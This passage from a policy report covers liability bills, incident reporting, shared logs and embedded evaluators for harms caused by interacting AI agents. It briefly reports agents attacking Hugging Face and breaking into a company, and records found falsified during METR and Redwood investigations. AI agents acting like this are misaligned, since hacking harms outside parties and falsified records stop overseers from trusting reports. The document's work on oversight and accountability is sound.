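- The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act addresses unintended actions most directly, and it would have suited the July attack, in which one developer's agents harmed an outsider. Requiring approval before release might have missed that attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. But the SAFE AI Act would do less for the patient, because it isn't clear that any model took an "unintended action". The models behind the three agents followed their instructions, and the error arose from the combination of agents.

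Other proposals deal only with liability. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Because the bill includes operators, it comes closer to covering whoever connected the parts, but its liability for hacking wouldn't extend to a wrong prescription.

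### Advice for companies whose agents meet

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues is the most detailed government-funded guidance on agents that cross organisational boundaries. It identifies who can act on each risk and marks the risks that no existing organisation can control. If the directory in the example has binding rules, its members can agree that every prescription must state a frequency. Otherwise, the care company can only limit what its own agent does.

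The framework is not binding and makes no policy recommendations, and it states that its publication does not commit the Australian government to anything. It also leaves out cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, which are often the cases that end up in court. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, published in January 2026, recommends that companies make named people accountable and divide duties among developers, deployers and users. This advice is useful for firms that know who their partners are.

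| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law | Model providers, to the Commission |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, for products sold after 9 December | Manufacturers, to injured individuals |
| California's bar on blaming the AI | Law | Developers, modifiers and users |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Bill | Developers and operators, for hacking |
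| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Developers, to a regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Developers, to a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers, to a regulator and to third parties |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developers, to third parties |
| Australian and Singaporean frameworks | Advice | Nobody, unless companies adopt them by contract |

### Records that three firms can match

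Whichever rule applies, someone has to prove what happened. In the example, the care company's log contains a request, the summariser's contains a summary and the pharmacy's contains an order, and none looks wrong by itself. If the pharmacy handles 50,000 orders a day and the firms' clocks may differ by up to a minute, an investigator who has only the time of the request has about 69 orders to choose from. If the care company's agent attaches a run number and every helper copies it into its own log, the investigator can identify the exact order.

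Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that record an agent's prompts, tool calls and the state of its surroundings as well as its outputs. Firms will hesitate to share these logs because they may contain patients' notes or trade secrets. Firms could instead give a neutral body a daily fingerprint of each log, which would reveal any later changes, and hand over the log itself only in a dispute.

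The law can give firms a reason to keep good records. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a firm that deletes its logs after a week could lose a case it might otherwise have won.

### Reporting incidents

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so on that schedule its first report would have been due by 25 July.

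These rules suit incidents that one developer can recognise. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a group of agents that breaks into a company without hurting anyone may fall outside it. The SAFE AI Act would add a federal duty to report, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but it too targets the companies that build frontier models.

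In the prescription case, the hospital sees an overdose and the pharmacy sees a valid order, so neither has reason to report a failure between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose shared hubs for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to approved overseers and monitoring systems so that attackers can't use the information. Overseers using a hub could notice that three hospitals had reported overdoses after orders from the same pair of agents. Accepting reports of near misses would also help, such as when a pharmacist catches the wrong frequency in time, because near misses are more common than injuries and firms have less reason to hide them.

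### Investigators inside the companies

A company's reports can cover only what it notices and chooses to disclose. Outsiders can find more, but only with enough access. For example, extra transcripts revealed to the METR and Redwood investigators that records had been falsified.

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer-term access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information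 and ask for delays.

An embedded assessor can ask about agents leaving each other notes on the day it starts. In June, an embedded assessor might have challenged the on-call staff's advice to let the run continue, if the agreed scope included it. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates an assessor's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't end the arrangement.

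Embedded assessors also have no authority outside the company they're placed in. An assessor at the developer of the pharmacy's model couldn't demand the summariser's logs. Aviation has a better system for accidents that involve several firms, but no equivalent exists for AI agents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can compel evidence from the airline, the manufacturer and everyone else involved. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the firms to cooperate.

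### Who can put it right

Even a perfect investigation may find that nobody did anything wrong. Baronchelli explains this with an idea from Thomas Hobbes, who held that a representative acting within its authority binds the person who gave it that authority. If a company's agent places an order, the company has to honour it. But when thousands of agents trade with one another, they settle on prices, standard terms and habits that no owner authorised. Baronchelli therefore asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

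Sometimes any one of the owners can prevent a bad outcome. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. The price of a textbook on flies reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone stepped in. Either seller could have prevented this by setting a maximum price.

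Other outcomes are outside any one owner's control. Baronchelli cites an experiment in which AI assistants choosing between similar products or academic papers favoured AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. Suppose 50 employers use agents to screen job applications, and each agent gives a particular applicant a 10% chance of an interview. If the agents judge independently, the chance that all 50 reject the applicant is about 0.5%. If they all run on one model and always agree, the chance is 90%. Each employer can defend its own decision but can't change the other 49.

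Hobbes's answer to disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer the approach of financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. In the applicant's case, an employer could reopen its own decision, the developer could correct the model, a regulator could order changes at all 50 employers, and a court could award compensation.

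This depends on somebody noticing the pattern. The applicant sees only 50 separate rejections. A regulator that waits for complaints would probably never hear about the pattern, so it would need the power to collect and compare decisions from many employers before anyone complains.
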